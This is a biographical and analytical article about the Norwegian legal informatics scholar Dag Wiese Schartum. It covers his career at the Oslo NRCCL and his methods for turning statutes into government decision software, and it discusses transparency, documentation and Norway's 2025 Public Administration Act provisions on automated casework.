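# Dag Wiese Schartum: career and work in legal informatics and data protection

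## Education, career and teaching at the University of Oslo

Dag Wiese Schartum is a Norwegian legal scholar who has spent his career at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL), part of the Faculty of Law at the University of Oslo. He studies how public authorities turn statutes into software that decides cases, and how data protection law should be written and applied. He took his doctorate in 1993, was a professor by 2000 and chaired the centre in 2008.

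### The field and two Norwegian legal terms

Schartum's field is legal informatics (*rettsinformatikk* in Norwegian), the study of law and information technology together. Part of it is fairly ordinary legal scholarship about technology, covering copyright in computer programs, software contracts, liability for electronic payments, and limits on what a company may do with its customers' data. The rest concerns technology as a tool for legal work, or "legal technology". The University of Oslo's *Legal technology* (2013) uses that term to cover search systems for statutes and judgments, programs that apply legal rules automatically, and tools that help lawmakers keep regulations consistent. The search systems came first. Lovdata, the database Norwegian lawyers use to look up statutes and judgments, has its roots in text retrieval studies that the Oslo researchers began in 1970. Schartum has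 mostly studied the programs that apply rules.

Those programs produce individual decisions (*enkeltvedtak*), in which a public authority settles the rights or duties of a particular person, for instance by granting a benefit or refusing a place at a school. Schartum (2012), in *Fra lovtekst til programkode* (From Statute Text to Program Code), explains why so many of these decisions rest on written rules. Under the Norwegian principle of legality, an authority needs a basis in statute or regulation before it can impose a duty, issue a ban or restrict a right. Parliament also legislates heavily where the principle does not require it, as with social security and admission to upper secondary schools and universities. An official in one of these areas therefore spends much of the day applying the same text to one person's facts after another, and governments have wanted to hand this kind of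 work to computers.

*Rettssikkerhet* is the idea that people must be protected against arbitrary or wrong decisions by the authorities. English has no exact equivalent. Schartum has used "rule of law" when translating his own titles, but that phrase usually refers to the constitutional order as a whole, while *rettssikkerhet* often concerns whether a particular applicant got a correct decision in a proper way. "Legal safeguards" is sometimes a closer translation. In Norway, many of these safeguards are duties under the Public Administration Act. The authority must give guidance, look into the facts properly and give reasons for its decision, and the person concerned can appeal. Lawmakers wrote these duties with human officials in mind. In much of his work, Schartum asks what happens to these duties when a program takes over some or all of the official's job.

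### The centre in Oslo

Schartum joined an already well-established research environment. In *Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law*, a short portrait of the centre for the law journal *SCRIPTed*, Schartum (2008) traces the centre's origin to 1970, when Knut S. Selmer and Jon Bing started research on computers and law. From 1971 the work had its own unit in the Department of Private Law, the Section for Electronic Data Processing, which Selmer headed. The NRCCL dates from 1981.

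The group published its first book on the legal protection of computer programs in 1973, and its members took an active part in the work of two expert committees that prepared Norway's first data protection statute, passed in 1978. From the mid-1970s the group also studied the use of computers in public administration. One of the first systems it studied was Norway's housing benefit system, which Bing discussed in his 1977 article on automation-friendly legislation, meaning legislation drafted so that a computer can apply its rules.

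In the 1990s this last line of research got its own section, for eGovernment studies (*Avdeling for forvaltningsinformatikk*, AFIN). Schartum dates its founding to 1993, but the university's page about legal technology gives 1994, the year the section's series of research notes began. The NRCCL hosted the section, but it belonged to several faculties and combined law with computer science and social science. By 2008 the centre and the section together had around thirty researchers and a library of some 10,000 volumes and 65 periodicals, which Schartum ranked among the best of its kind in the world.

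Schartum also explained why the centre covered so many topics. Research on information technology often involves both private law (contracts, property, liability) and public law (what the state may do), and he thought combining the two was often useful even when it wasn't necessary. For example, he said that people who study automatic business transactions can learn from research on automated government decisions. As chair of the centre, he had an interest in making this argument, but it also fits his own career, which has moved between administrative law and data protection from the start.

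### Doctorate and posts

Schartum defended his thesis, *Rettssikkerhet og systemutvikling i offentlig forvaltning* (roughly, "Rule of law and systems development in public administration"), in 1993 for the degree of dr. juris, the Norwegian doctorate in law. He studied how Norwegian central government turned administrative legislation into program code, and examined the code of its automated decision systems as a lawyer would. He later described the aim as identifying and discussing the legally relevant parts of systems development. He gave many opinions on how the law should change, but did not intend the thesis as a guide to how developers and lawyers should do this work, which he developed later through his teaching.

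He published on both of his subjects immediately afterwards. The University of Oslo lists two articles by him from 1994. The first, in *Nordisk Administrativt Tidsskrift*, is about how authorities investigate individual cases when they handle them in bulk. The second, in the law journal *Lov og Rett*, is about what the European Community's revised draft data protection directive might mean for Norwegian public administration. The same list includes shorter pieces from the 1990s on health and information technology, data protection and freedom of the press, and "self-service" administration, several of them talks or contributions to public debate. For the centre's twenty-fifth anniversary, he wrote a chapter of about forty pages on the legal problems of computerised case-processing, Schartum (1995), in *Dirt in the Machinery of Government*.

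Schartum was a professor at the eGovernment section by November 2000, according to the foreword to his report on the delegation of public authority (Schartum, 2000). The report dealt with how government can keep control of its powers as it exercises more and more of them through IT systems. In 2008 he signed his portrait of the NRCCL as professor and chair of the centre. He also led the centre's data protection research for a time, working with Lee A. Bygrave, according to a University of Oslo page written no earlier than 2006. The eGovernment section chaired a research forum for data protection and information security, a loose network linking the Oslo group to other research organisations.

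### Teaching

Schartum put much of his effort into the eGovernment study programmes. In 2008 they consisted of a bachelor's and a master's degree, five years in all, and took students from inside and outside the law faculty. The NRCCL ran a separate one-year international master's programme in information and communication technology law. Students had been writing master's theses at the section since at least 1996.

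These students needed a method, and Schartum wrote one for them in stages. In 1998 he finished a "preliminary edition" of a textbook that turned material from the thesis into guidance for lawyers and user representatives on how to handle the legal side of building a decision system. He revised it modestly in 2000. By the spring of 2011 he considered it long overdue for revision and began to rewrite it completely. The result, in August 2012, was *Fra lovtekst til programkode*. The new version was much longer. It covered the statutes that govern development work as well as those that go into the code, and it expanded a closing chapter on using what developers learn to write better regulations. Schartum called this edition preliminary too, and asked readers for corrections. A book on the same subject followed in 2018.

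In *Introduksjon til rettslige beslutningssystemer og beslutningsstøtte*, a lecture for beginners on the course DRI1001, Schartum (2004) drew a scale of automation from 0 to 100 per cent. Towards the low end, an official reads the authentic legal sources in a text database and does the rest by hand. Towards the high end, a decision system applies rules that developers have already transformed into program code. Support systems, which help officials without replacing them, fall in between. Another slide traced a typical case from its start, through the collection of data from other authorities and private bodies, to the decision, which may feed into new cases elsewhere.

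The corresponding master's course was FINF4021, on the automated application of law. The course plan for 2020 lists Schartum as lecturer (University of Oslo, 2020). His lecture on 26 February gave an overview of transformation, his word for turning statutes and other legal sources into program code, and discussed which legal sources a system should build on. Later sessions covered building data protection and *rettssikkerhet* into systems, documenting the legal content of the software, and automation-friendly legislation. The set reading for each of these topics included a chapter or a few sections of his 2018 book, so students learned the subject largely in his terms and in his order. The reading also included an article by Bygrave on data protection by design, the requirement in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that developers build protection of personal data into a system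 when they make it.

Three years later, the course's format had changed more than its content. The University of Oslo (2023) announced about twenty numbered, recorded lectures for students to watch on their own, a working seminar in late March, and a closing lecture in person on 12 April. The reading list had grown to include European guidelines on data protection by design and a 2020 text by Waddington. Schartum was both course leader and lecturer.

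### Yearbooks, projects and a history of the centre

Schartum and Anne Gunn B. Bekken also edited the 2008 and 2010 volumes of *Yulex*, which the centre called its "Christmas book". It was a yearly selection of articles by the centre's staff, meant to show the breadth of their work. *Yulex 2010* (Schartum and Bekken, 2010) includes a study of biometric systems at borders, pieces on information security in schools and on the lawyer of 2020, and a presentation of the year's doctoral theses. A yearbook of this kind has much less standing than a refereed journal, but it let staff publish quickly and showed outsiders what the centre was doing.

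Schartum led the Norwegian part of SMART and RESPECT, two EU research projects on surveillance. He also published in English. *Articles by Dag Wiese Schartum* on lawpub.se lists a 2006 article on proactive law from the government's perspective, a 2010 article on developing eGovernment systems, and a 2018 article on the factual basis of automated individual decisions.

In the summer of 2018, Schartum initiated a book on the history of the centre for its fiftieth anniversary in March 2020. Two historians of technology wrote it, one of them while working at the centre as a researcher, and Schartum commented on the manuscript. The book covers five decades of data protection, the technology used in law, and the law governing technology.

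### Colleagues

Schartum took up questions that his older colleague Jon Bing had worked on. Bing was a law professor and science fiction writer whose 1982 doctoral thesis on how legal information is communicated shaped later Norwegian research on legal databases. In an obituary, Weitzenboeck (2015) recalls that most leading researchers in artificial intelligence and law had visited the NRCCL, and that Bing invited students, alumni and colleagues home once a month for a "Monday Club". Bing and Schartum wrote *Public administration and information technology* (1995) together. In the preface to his GDPR textbook, dated December 2019, Schartum thanked Bing and Selmer as two of the pioneers of data protection law, who had been among the first in Norway to open a debate on the subject and to put into words what it is about.

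Schartum's collaboration with Lee A. Bygrave was longer and centred on data protection. Bygrave defended a doctoral thesis on the rationale and limits of data protection law in 2001, and Schartum has described it as an international standard work. The two then wrote a Norwegian textbook, *Personvern i informasjonssamfunnet* (Data Protection in the Information Society), which went through three editions between 2004 and 2016. When Schartum wrote about the GDPR on his own, he credited much of his knowledge of the field to their joint work and their discussions of the regulation's central provisions.

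Arild Jansen worked with Schartum on eGovernment. The University of Oslo's *Yulex 2008* (2008) contains an article by Jansen and Einar Løvdal on how information technology can reform public agencies, followed by one by Schartum on systems development from a legal perspective. The two articles fairly represent the section's mix of organisational change and legal method.

### Recent work and present position

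In 2024 Schartum published one of the fortieth-anniversary articles in Lov&Data, the Nordic journal of legal informatics that Bing first edited. It covers fifty years of rights for people whose data others process. His book *Lovgivning i et digitalt samfunn* (Legislation in a Digital Society) appeared in 2025 in the centre's CompLex series and is free to download. The book is about how lawmakers can use statutes both to promote and to control algorithms. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, professor of administrative law and digitalisation at the University of Copenhagen, reviewed it in Lov&Data (2025) and wanted it to be compulsory reading for people involved in lawmaking in the Nordic countries and the EU.

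Motzfeldt's review lists Schartum as "Professor, Dr. Jur.". When he presented the book's ideas in an earlier issue of Lov&Data (2025), he signed with his name and the NRCCL, without a title. His last confirmed university post is professor at the NRCCL and its eGovernment section, as listed in the FINF4021 plan for spring 2023.

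## How statutes become program code

Before a computer can apply a statute, someone has to decide what the text means and write the result in a programming language. This process, called transformation, is the central idea in Schartum's writing on public administration.

In his doctoral thesis, Schartum rejected the word "translation" for turning statutes into program code. He reasoned, as quoted in a University of Oslo lecture, that the people who do the work select from the text and add to it, so it differs in principle from translation. The lecture also quotes Jon Bing, who in 1984 called the program an alternative representation of the legal norm, which suggests one norm in two forms. In his 2012 manuscript, *Fra lovtekst til programkode*, Schartum went further, arguing that the content changes even if nobody makes a mistake, because a statute can be read in several ways and code in only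 one.

After the thesis, Schartum introduced the subject to English-language readers with "Dirt in the Machinery of Government?" in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* in 1994. The paper also appeared in the Oslo centre's anniversary book in 1995. The library record for the 1995 version lists both the Public Administration Act and the National Insurance Act among its subjects, so he was already treating procedure and benefit law together.

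His fullest account in Norwegian is the 2018 book *Digitalisering av offentlig forvaltning – Fra lovtekst til programkode* (Digitalisation of Public Administration: From Statute Text to Program Code). The 2019 lecture plan for *INF4021* at the University of Oslo assigns chapter 7 for legal sources and chapter 8 for their transformation into program code. The 2012 manuscript covers the two topics in the same order. *From Legal Sources to Programming Code* (Schartum 2020), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, presented the subject to an international audience. He noted there that public administration had used computers for more than fifty-five years and that modern tax and social insurance would not be feasible without them, and he saw how to use them as the open question.

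### Collecting the legal sources

Developers first decide which law belongs in the code. Schartum separates "law as content" from "law as framework". The special statute behind a scheme, such as the Tax Act or the student support Act, supplies content because it sets out which facts the agency considers and what it calculates. General statutes such as the Public Administration Act mostly remain framework, which developers must comply with but do not program. But if an agency wants its system to write the reasons for each decision automatically, the provisions on giving reasons also become content.

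The next step is to collect the legal sources. Schartum lists sixteen possible ones, from statutes, regulations and preparatory works to internal circulars, statements by the Parliamentary Ombudsman and legal literature. Unusually, he includes the program code of existing systems, which can show how an agency has decided a very large number of cases, something lawyers otherwise find hard to study. He would let the code decide a question where other sources give no answer. Where they conflict with the code, he asks how widely people knew of the solution, how many cases it covered, for how long, and whether its makers had legal reasons for it or merely found it easier to program. He also warns against copying old code into a new system without examining it, since an old misreading of the law could then gain authority through repetition.

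Schartum wants developers to choose sources by written criteria, so that outsiders can check the selection. His running example is the cash-for-care benefit (*kontantstøtte*), a payment for small children who do not use a publicly subsidised kindergarten place, or use one only part-time. A Lovdata search using the criterion "all Acts that contain the word *kontantstøtte*" found five Acts besides the benefit's own, including the Tax Act and the Kindergarten Act. The same criterion is too narrow for Supreme Court judgments. The child must be "resident in the realm", so a judgment about residence under the population registration rules may matter even if it never mentions the benefit. Developers can therefore lose meaning while selecting sources, before they write any code.

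### Interpreting for every case in advance

An official who handles a claim for unemployment benefit answers only the legal questions which that claim raises. Schartum calls this case-driven interpretation. The developers of a decision system have to work in a system-driven way and answer, in principle, every question the statute could raise for anyone. It may be obvious where most people live, but the definition of "resident" must also cover someone who travels back and forth between Norway and another country. The developers cannot choose a data source until they have settled that definition.

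Lawyers know how to resolve a doubtful point in a text, but they have no method for finding all such points. Schartum regards this as a gap in legal method that his own procedure may help to fill.

Many of the questions are so detailed that no judgment or preparatory work answers them. The purpose of the statute, cost and technical convenience then count for more. For example, an agency may prefer a definition slightly different from the one behind another agency's machine-readable data. If it can find tenable legal arguments that the two definitions are the same, it will readily choose that reading, because it can then fetch the data automatically. Schartum accepts this as long as the cheaper reading is fully acceptable in law, and he lists unfair results as a strong reason to choose differently. That condition is important because the agency applying it also saves money by choosing the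 cheaper reading.

### Fixing the exact rules

The next task is to rewrite the provisions in the form "IF these facts, THEN this legal effect". In Schartum's method, the lawyers first sort the provisions by the stage of the case at which they apply. Formal criteria, such as a signed application, determine whether the agency can consider the case. Substantive criteria determine whether the applicant qualifies. The remaining provisions govern the content of the decision, such as the amount.

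The lawyers then go through the text twice more. First they mark every piece of information the rules require and give it a name close to the statute's wording, such as "child's age" or "agreed hours". On the second pass they mark the operations: comparisons, sums, and the logical words "and", "or" and "not". Statutes are often imprecise about the logical words. One section of the National Insurance Act lists four conditions for counting as a genuine jobseeker without any "and" between them, though an applicant must meet all four. The lawyers also record who does what in each provision, and then use judgments, preparatory works and agency practice to settle the remaining doubts.

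They write the results in a legal requirements specification, which may be in structured Norwegian or pseudocode. Pseudocode is laid out like a program but uses ordinary words, so a lawyer can check it and a programmer can build from it.

Schartum's notes on the cash-for-care Act show how easily errors can enter when a statute is turned into code. The Act covers children "between 1 and 3 years", and he expects the age condition to cause almost no trouble. He writes the operation as 1 ≤ age ≤ 3, while in a help text he drafts for the same field, the child must have turned one and must not have turned four. Under the formula, a child of three and a half passes if the system stores age in completed years, but fails if it calculates the age as 3.5 from the date of birth. His note on residence gives the range as 0 to 12 months, but the Act requires a stay of *more* than 12 months, so a programmer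 who took the note literally would reverse the condition. These are shorthand notes in a teaching example, and a careful team would probably catch both problems, but they are a good argument for checking the code against the specification afterwards, as he insists.

Sometimes the statute has a gap. The benefit is 80 per cent of the full amount for up to 8 agreed kindergarten hours a week and 60 per cent for 9 to 16 hours, so eight and a half hours falls under neither rate. An official would round up or down without much thought, but a program needs a rule. Schartum has a separate step for such additions, in which developers specify content with no direct basis in the legal sources.

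### From specification to code

Schartum leaves the programming itself to the literature on systems development, but he notes that developers can place a rule in a program module, in the definition of a database or in a table of stored values. A table is easier to update than code, which matters when the law changes often. He cites a study by Hildonen that found 79 changes to the National Insurance Act's provisions on parental benefit between 1997 and 2011, about five a year. Of these, 38 concerned the information the agency needed and 41 concerned the operations it had to perform.

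Programming often exposes legal questions that the lawyers missed. They then have to revise the specification so that it matches the finished code when the responsible authority approves the system. Schartum compares the process to a salmon ladder, because developers must often return to earlier stages.

Schartum has a "fundamentally positive" view of automated case-processing. A legally correct system gives correct results in every case, while an official can have a bad day. It is also easier to train and check a small group of developers than a large number of officials. However, if the code misinterprets a statute, the error affects everyone whose case depends on it until somebody notices.

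### Facts in a fixed form

A correct decision depends on data as well as correct rules. In the 2018 article *From Facts to Decision Data*, Schartum examines decision data, which are the facts of a case in a form that a system can process. Some of them determine whether a person qualifies for a right or has a duty, and others determine the details of the result, such as the amount of tax.

To produce decision data, someone must interpret the words in the statute and decide whether the person's actual circumstances match them. Schartum uses the phrase "support a child" as an example. It is usually plain whether someone supports a child, but less so when a man's late wife's 17-year-old lives in his household, has an income and is rarely home more than twice a week. An official working by hand can leave the question open, look at the rest of the case and come back to it. A system that accepts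 only "yes" or "no" does not let the official enter "do not know".

The fixed form can also exclude legally relevant facts. For example, a statute may refer to children under 18, while its purpose and preparatory works suggest that certain disabled 18-year-olds should, in rare cases, also count. If the system has only a yes/no field for "child under 18", nobody can record the applicant's disability. An agency that treats such a system as legally valid rules out an interpretation that the legislator allowed.

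Assessing facts by hand is expensive, so agencies look for data that already exist. They can reuse the facts behind an earlier decision or the decision itself. Schartum considers the decision more reliable because once the immigration authorities have granted citizenship, for example, that fact is settled. Agencies can also draw on public registers and on data that private businesses hold about their employees and customers. Another option is to ask citizens to assess and enter the facts of their own cases, but he doubts that this will work in complicated areas of law, where many people lack the knowledge or motivation and some will be tempted to distort their answers.

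In 2012, Schartum described a risk in reusing another agency's data. Suppose two Acts define "cohabitant" (*samboer*) in almost the same way. An agency that uses the other agency's data on cohabitants may then apply its own rule correctly to a person who is not a cohabitant under its own Act, and reach the wrong decision. He treats this as a data protection problem because the information about the person is wrong, and as a problem of *rettssikkerhet* because the decision may be wrong too.

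Legislators can avoid the dispute by making the register decisive. The Norwegian Housing Benefit Act counts the income of everyone registered at the address, even people who have never lived there. Schartum observes that registered facts then take priority over real ones. A household may therefore lawfully receive less help because of a person who lives somewhere else.

### An invented benefit

In an invented example, an Act grants 3,000 kroner a month to "anyone who lives with a child and has an income under 200,000 kroner". Ida earned 230,000 kroner last year and had 40,000 in tax deductions, which leaves 190,000. Her eight-year-old son sleeps at her flat six nights out of fourteen, but his registered address is with his father.

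The programmer has to decide whether "income" means income before or after deductions, and whether to look at the last calendar year or the last twelve months. "Live with" could refer to the address in the Population Register or to where the child actually sleeps, and in the latter case the programmer needs a minimum number of nights. One team might write:

```
IF child_registered_at_applicants_address = yes
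AND income_before_deductions < 200000
THEN pay 3000 per month
```

Another might write:

```
IF child_nights_per_fortnight >= 5
AND income_after_deductions < 200000
THEN pay 3000 per month
```

Ida gets nothing from the first program and 36,000 kroner a year from the second. Two other programs could each combine one team's reading of "income" with the other team's reading of "live with", and Ida would get nothing from either. All four programs are based on defensible readings of the same sentence and would run without an error message.

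Suppose a court has confirmed the second team's reading, and the agency fetches Ida's income from the tax authority. The tax authority's "income" field contains the figure before deductions, so the program compares 230,000 with 200,000 and turns her down. The rule in the code is correct, but Ida has lost 36,000 kroner a year because the two agencies use "income" for different amounts.

### Discretion and systems that learn from data

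Developers can write out the rules described so far in full, but Norwegian administrative law also contains many provisions that let an authority act on what it finds "reasonable" or "justifiable". The University of Oslo lecture contrasts the tax on a given income, which follows from fixed rules, with an asylum seeker's need for protection or the best interests of a child, which call for judgement.

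Schartum argues that nobody can fully automate such discretion, even in principle. Legislators use words like "reasonable" because they cannot list every situation in advance, and new ones can always arise. He allows for partial solutions. Developers can program the situations that practice has already recognised as reasonable, as long as the applicant gets a warning and a chance to raise others. Alternatively, an official can make the assessment and enter the result as "yes" or "no", or make it after the automated steps.

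His second argument is legal. A provision that grants discretion may also impose a duty to exercise it, and even an advanced algorithm may fail to satisfy that duty. He says that each provision needs its own answer and does not draw a general ban from the argument.

The difference between the two arguments matters for machine learning, where a system derives patterns from data without developers writing out each rule. The argument about listing situations concerns programmers who write rules in advance. It is weaker against a system that generalises from thousands of earlier decisions, because such a system needs no list, but the argument from duty applies as before.

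Schartum says fairly little about machine learning in the 2018 article and discusses it mainly as a way of producing facts. Sensors could record a person's movements or heartbeat, and machine learning could combine those records with statistics and other data. As a "radical possibility" he imagines a legal concept of sickness built from patterns in this data, so that a system could declare someone on sickness benefit fit for work. He expects technologies that are "reading reality" without going through a human mind to become much more important. He also calls them "reason-less" and wants legislation on the equipment and its documentation, so that people can still contest the facts in their cases.

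In a footnote he says that human decisions lie behind machine learning too, because people do the programming and training. He concedes that these people do not survey the possible effects of their contributions. This is a large concession, because his own method relies on comparing the code with a written specification. Ida's lawyer could find the line that defines "income" and argue that it is wrong, but there might be no such line if a model had learned from old cases whom to pay.

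## Who should control the legal rules inside government software

Ida's lawyer could challenge the agency's definition of "income" only after finding out what it was. In *Law and algorithms in the public domain*, published in a Nordic journal of applied ethics, Schartum (2016) considered who should settle such definitions and who should be able to read them. He argued that some of the work of developing government systems resembles legislation and that very few people can follow it, and he called this work "hidden" quasi-legislation.

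### The quasi-legislation argument

Schartum starts with legislators, who pass much of the law on taxes, pensions and benefits knowing that computers will apply it, but often write as if an official were going to read the text and consider each case. Norway's housing benefit system made decisions without any human assessment as early as 1972. In his view, legislators who want automated decisions should also deal with how automation affects the substance of the law.

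Statutes normally leave some questions open, however. Nordrum (2019), a colleague in public law at the University of Oslo, pointed out in *Spenninger mellom ønsket om å digitalisere og godt lovspråk* (Tensions between the Wish to Digitalise and Good Statutory Language) that a statute gives somebody authority and need not decide everything itself. Many institutions then make its meaning more precise over time. This is a good defence of open-ended statutes in general, but a weaker answer to Schartum's complaint that politicians ask for both individual assessment and cheap automatic processing, and leave developers to decide which to prioritise.

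The developers also have to make the smaller choices that Parliament left open, such as which pension registers to use to identify a "retired person", or whether a "week" in a benefit rule means five, six or seven days.

Even if a statute ultimately has one correct reading, which is the orthodox view in Nordrum's list of the features of statutes, the agency's reading is the only one in use until a court considers the question, and that may never happen. On the orthodox view, developers only interpret the law. They can find it or miss it, but they can't make it, and a court that later considered the word "week" would declare what it had meant all along. But an agency that picks a reading because it fits the data it can already get is making a decision about administration, even if it calls that decision interpretation.

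Schartum adds that these answers decide every case the system handles. Agencies have long issued circulars on interpreting statutes, but officials can overlook or ignore a circular, whereas a program applies its rules every time. Agencies also tend to write circulars after a problem arises, while developers have to decide how to read the statute before the first case arrives.

The code is not legally binding, though. An applicant can appeal, and a court can reject the agency's interpretation of the law. Schartum concedes this in a footnote, where he calls Norwegian decision systems "quasi-binding" because they express only the government's view of the law but bind people in practice. He also thinks most of them are legally correct. How much they bind people in practice depends on how many cases an official still sees. The immigration authorities have fully automated only about 30 per cent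 of citizenship cases, according to Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet's *Høring av forslag om endringer i statsborgerloven og statsborgerforskriften*. The State Housing Bank makes more than 1.5 million individual decisions a year, as a committee of Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, noted in 2026, so few applicants there can expect an official to notice if the program applies the statute incorrectly.

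Schartum's picture of experts who interpret the law "once and for all" is somewhat dated. Since 2018 Nav, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, has built its systems in teams that typically work in cycles of one to four weeks. Such a team can correct its interpretation after seeing how it affects real cases, which weakens the contrast with circulars. But the teams still make basic legal choices. For *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning* (Reliable and Trustworthy Digital Welfare Administration), Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff and observed two of Nav's product areas. They found that the teams discuss and decide very basic legal questions far down in the organisation. The teams work to deadlines and seem to have no common method for deciding which questions to ask, in what order, or at what level to answer them. These findings strongly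 support Schartum's claim about who makes the choices. They concern conventional programming, because Nav does not yet use AI to apply the law.

The remaining complaint is about secrecy. Anyone can follow the proposals and arguments for a bill in Parliament, while developers make their choices in private and people see only the decisions in their own cases. Secrecy didn't begin with computers, since officials who work by hand also interpret the law in files that outsiders never read. A program makes openness easier, because one document could set out the interpretation that applies to every applicant. No agency could have produced such a document for a thousand officials working separately. Schartum allows for this when he calls the systems closed *unless* the agency produces accessible documentation. Publishing the rules would answer the complaint about secrecy, but developers would still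 choose them.

### Three ways to open the process

The mildest of Schartum's proposals leaves Parliament's work as it is. The government would tell the agency to establish, document and publish the fixed rules it needs, and people could ask the courts to review them. He thinks that if even a small percentage of taxpayers or benefit recipients complained that a system's rules were based on a misreading of the law, the agency would face a huge and expensive burden, often one it could not cope with. However, some of those complaints would be justified, and a single successful one could correct the rule for everyone.

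A more formal solution is to turn the agency's choices into binding regulations. Parliament would authorise the agency to define terms, choose data sources and fill gaps, within limits and after public consultation. If the agency planned to take addresses from the Population Register and stakeholders objected that its updating routines were inadequate, they could demand another source or a supplementary one, and the ministry could settle the dispute. Consultation makes a regulation more legitimate, but the drawback is that the regulation still binds the applicant. People can argue against a published interpretation in their own case, but they have much less room to argue against a valid regulation, even if it fits their household badly. Smuha (2024) warns in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on algorithmic regulation, that public authorities' reliance on such regulation can erode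 the protection that the rule of law gives people.

Schartum's most ambitious proposal is to address the technical questions while the statute is being drafted. A team would analyse each draft provision and report to the experts writing the bill. He tests this on a Welsh definition of "partner" that includes couples who live together and treat each other as spouses. The team would look for a register with reliable data that match the definition. If it found none, it would look for an acceptable definition that an existing register could support, and work out what a new register or manual checks would cost. His alternative definition covers couples who share a registered address and either have done so for at least two years or are the registered parents of a child.

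Schartum calls the result "terrible prose" and doesn't claim that it would be politically acceptable. He wants politicians to see the choice and make it themselves, and they may well prefer individual assessment and accept the expense. His new version also has a problem he doesn't mention, because it still refers to "a couple", and two flatmates can share a registered address for years. A program would have to treat them as partners or send the case to an official for the kind of check he rewrote the definition to avoid.

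### What an authority should record and publish

All three proposals require somebody to write down what the program does in legal terms, and Schartum compares three ways of doing this. Agencies can describe the most important choices in ordinary language, which most people can read but which is less precise than the code. They can publish the pseudocode from the requirements specification. Once somebody has confirmed that the finished program follows it, lawyers and others who need the details can use it to see which rules the program applies. Or agencies can publish the code itself, which is complete and exact but which only a small group of programmers can understand. Applicants and their lawyers need different versions, so an agency that takes openness seriously would have to publish at least the plain description and the pseudocode.

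Schartum compares the situation with ancient Rome. The Twelve Tables were public, but the priests kept secret the technical rules for bringing a claim and interpreting the law. In 304 BC Gnaeus Flavius, the secretary of their council, published those rules, and ordinary Romans could then predict how the law would treat them. Schartum thinks modern agencies are building a similar layer of detailed rules under the published statutes, though mostly without intending to keep them secret.

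He returned to documentation in his 2018 book and at an open seminar in March 2023, which was also an extended lecture for his master's students. The organisers asked which legal interpretations the program code contains and how outsiders can find out how a system processes a case before a decision. According to the programme, UiO's *Forklarbarhet og dokumentasjon av forvaltningens datasystemer*, Schartum spoke about the documentation duties that already applied. A director from the National Archives discussed how well agencies document their systems, an adviser from the local authorities' association presented proposals for statutory duties, and a legal director from Nav explained how Nav documents the legal content of its systems.

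Nav had not solved the problem by the time the OsloMet researchers finished their study. Kristiansen (2026), in *Kan være uklart hvilke juridiske tolkninger Navs koding av regelverket bygger på*, reports that they found the coding work can be partly unsystematic and poorly documented, and that it can be unclear which legal interpretations the code rests on. If Nav itself can't tell which interpretation a program contains, it can't publish that interpretation. Knut Fossestøl, who led the study with Julia Köhler-Olsen, called the lack of a common method "potentially very serious".

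### Statutes written for automation

Documentation deals with choices developers have already made, while automation-friendly legislation would leave them fewer to make. The idea of such legislation goes back to the first government computers. In the late 1950s, West German legislators changed amounts in their tax laws to make them divisible by twelve, which made monthly sums easier to calculate. In a 2019 lecture, Schartum pointed out that drafting rules for a computer to apply presupposes a decision to automate them.

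He advised lawmakers to think of a cake recipe and put provisions in the order in which an authority will apply them, with clear cross-references and no gaps. He also advised them to name every type of information that a decision depends on, use the same word for it throughout, and where possible give that word the meaning it already has in a public register. He often prefers to put the definitions in the explanatory notes to the bill rather than in the statute.

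Schartum argues that nobody can fully program discretion, and in the lecture he went further, saying that lawmakers should consider whether they actually want discretion in a given provision. If they don't, they can let a fixed or learning algorithm do a similar job and state the conditions, such as a way to check that the results are lawful. He is asking Parliament to replace the discretion openly, so that developers don't do it covertly.

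The title of Nordrum's talk at the same conference on legislation states his objection, that the wish to digitalise can conflict with good statutory language. He quoted Danish guidance that lawmakers should use objective criteria, unambiguous terms and concepts shared between statutes. But a statute also has to be intelligible to an indefinite range of readers, fit in with the rest of the legal system, and express a political compromise that several authors reached in a limited time. It is abstract and dense, and it may have to last unchanged for years. A text that gave a computer every answer would be longer and would leave less for courts and agencies to work out from experience.

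Schartum comes closest to replying in his lecture when he claims that automation-friendly statutes are also easier for people to read, because people and machines both need clear directions for reaching a correct result. He had already insisted in 2016 that he wanted logically strict texts in natural language, with concise and consistent terms, not statutes in programming style. The claim is convincing for the order of provisions and for consistent vocabulary, which help any reader, but much less so for definitions tied to registers, as his own definition of "partner" shows. The explanatory notes he prefers would keep some of that detail out of the statute, and Nordrum also lists such notes, along with regulations, guidance and court decisions, as places to make a rule precise. But an applicant who reads only the statute would then miss the definition that decides the case.

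### The new Public Administration Act

On 8 May 2019, at a memorial seminar for Jon Bing, Schartum applied these ideas to a committee's proposal for a new Public Administration Act, the statute that governs nearly all Norwegian casework. Schartum (2019), in *Lovregulering av offentlig digital forvaltning*, observed that older statutes rest on unspoken assumptions that employees do the casework, that they meet the people concerned, and that somebody assesses each case individually. He argued that lawmakers should find out which assumptions still hold and openly replace the others.

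He named three things to regulate: how authorities develop their systems, what the systems contain and do, and how authorities use them. Since so much now depends on development, he asked whether the old duty to investigate a case properly should lead to new requirements for the organisation, skills and methods of development work. He also wanted procedural duties that a system can carry out itself, such as giving reasons for a decision. He warned against "double alienation", in which a reader faces unfamiliar law about unfamiliar technology. He claimed that abstract rules that mention no recognisable technology were the hardest to understand.

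Parliament passed the Act in June 2025. It replaces the Act of 1967 and builds on the committee's proposal, as Stortinget's *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Lov om saksbehandlingen i offentlig forvaltning (forvaltningsloven)* explains. The provisions on automation are in sections 11 to 13 of Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025):

- Under section 11, an authority may automate its casework, including the decisions, if it meets the other procedural requirements and the legal basis for the decision does not stand in the way. It needs specific legal authority for decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects for a person.
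- Section 12 gives people affected by such decisions a right to an explanation and to a manual check. The authority must also prevent errors in the data and unjustified discrimination, and use suitable mathematical and statistical methods.
- Section 13 requires authorities to document the legal content of automated casework systems and to publish the documentation unless special considerations weigh against it.

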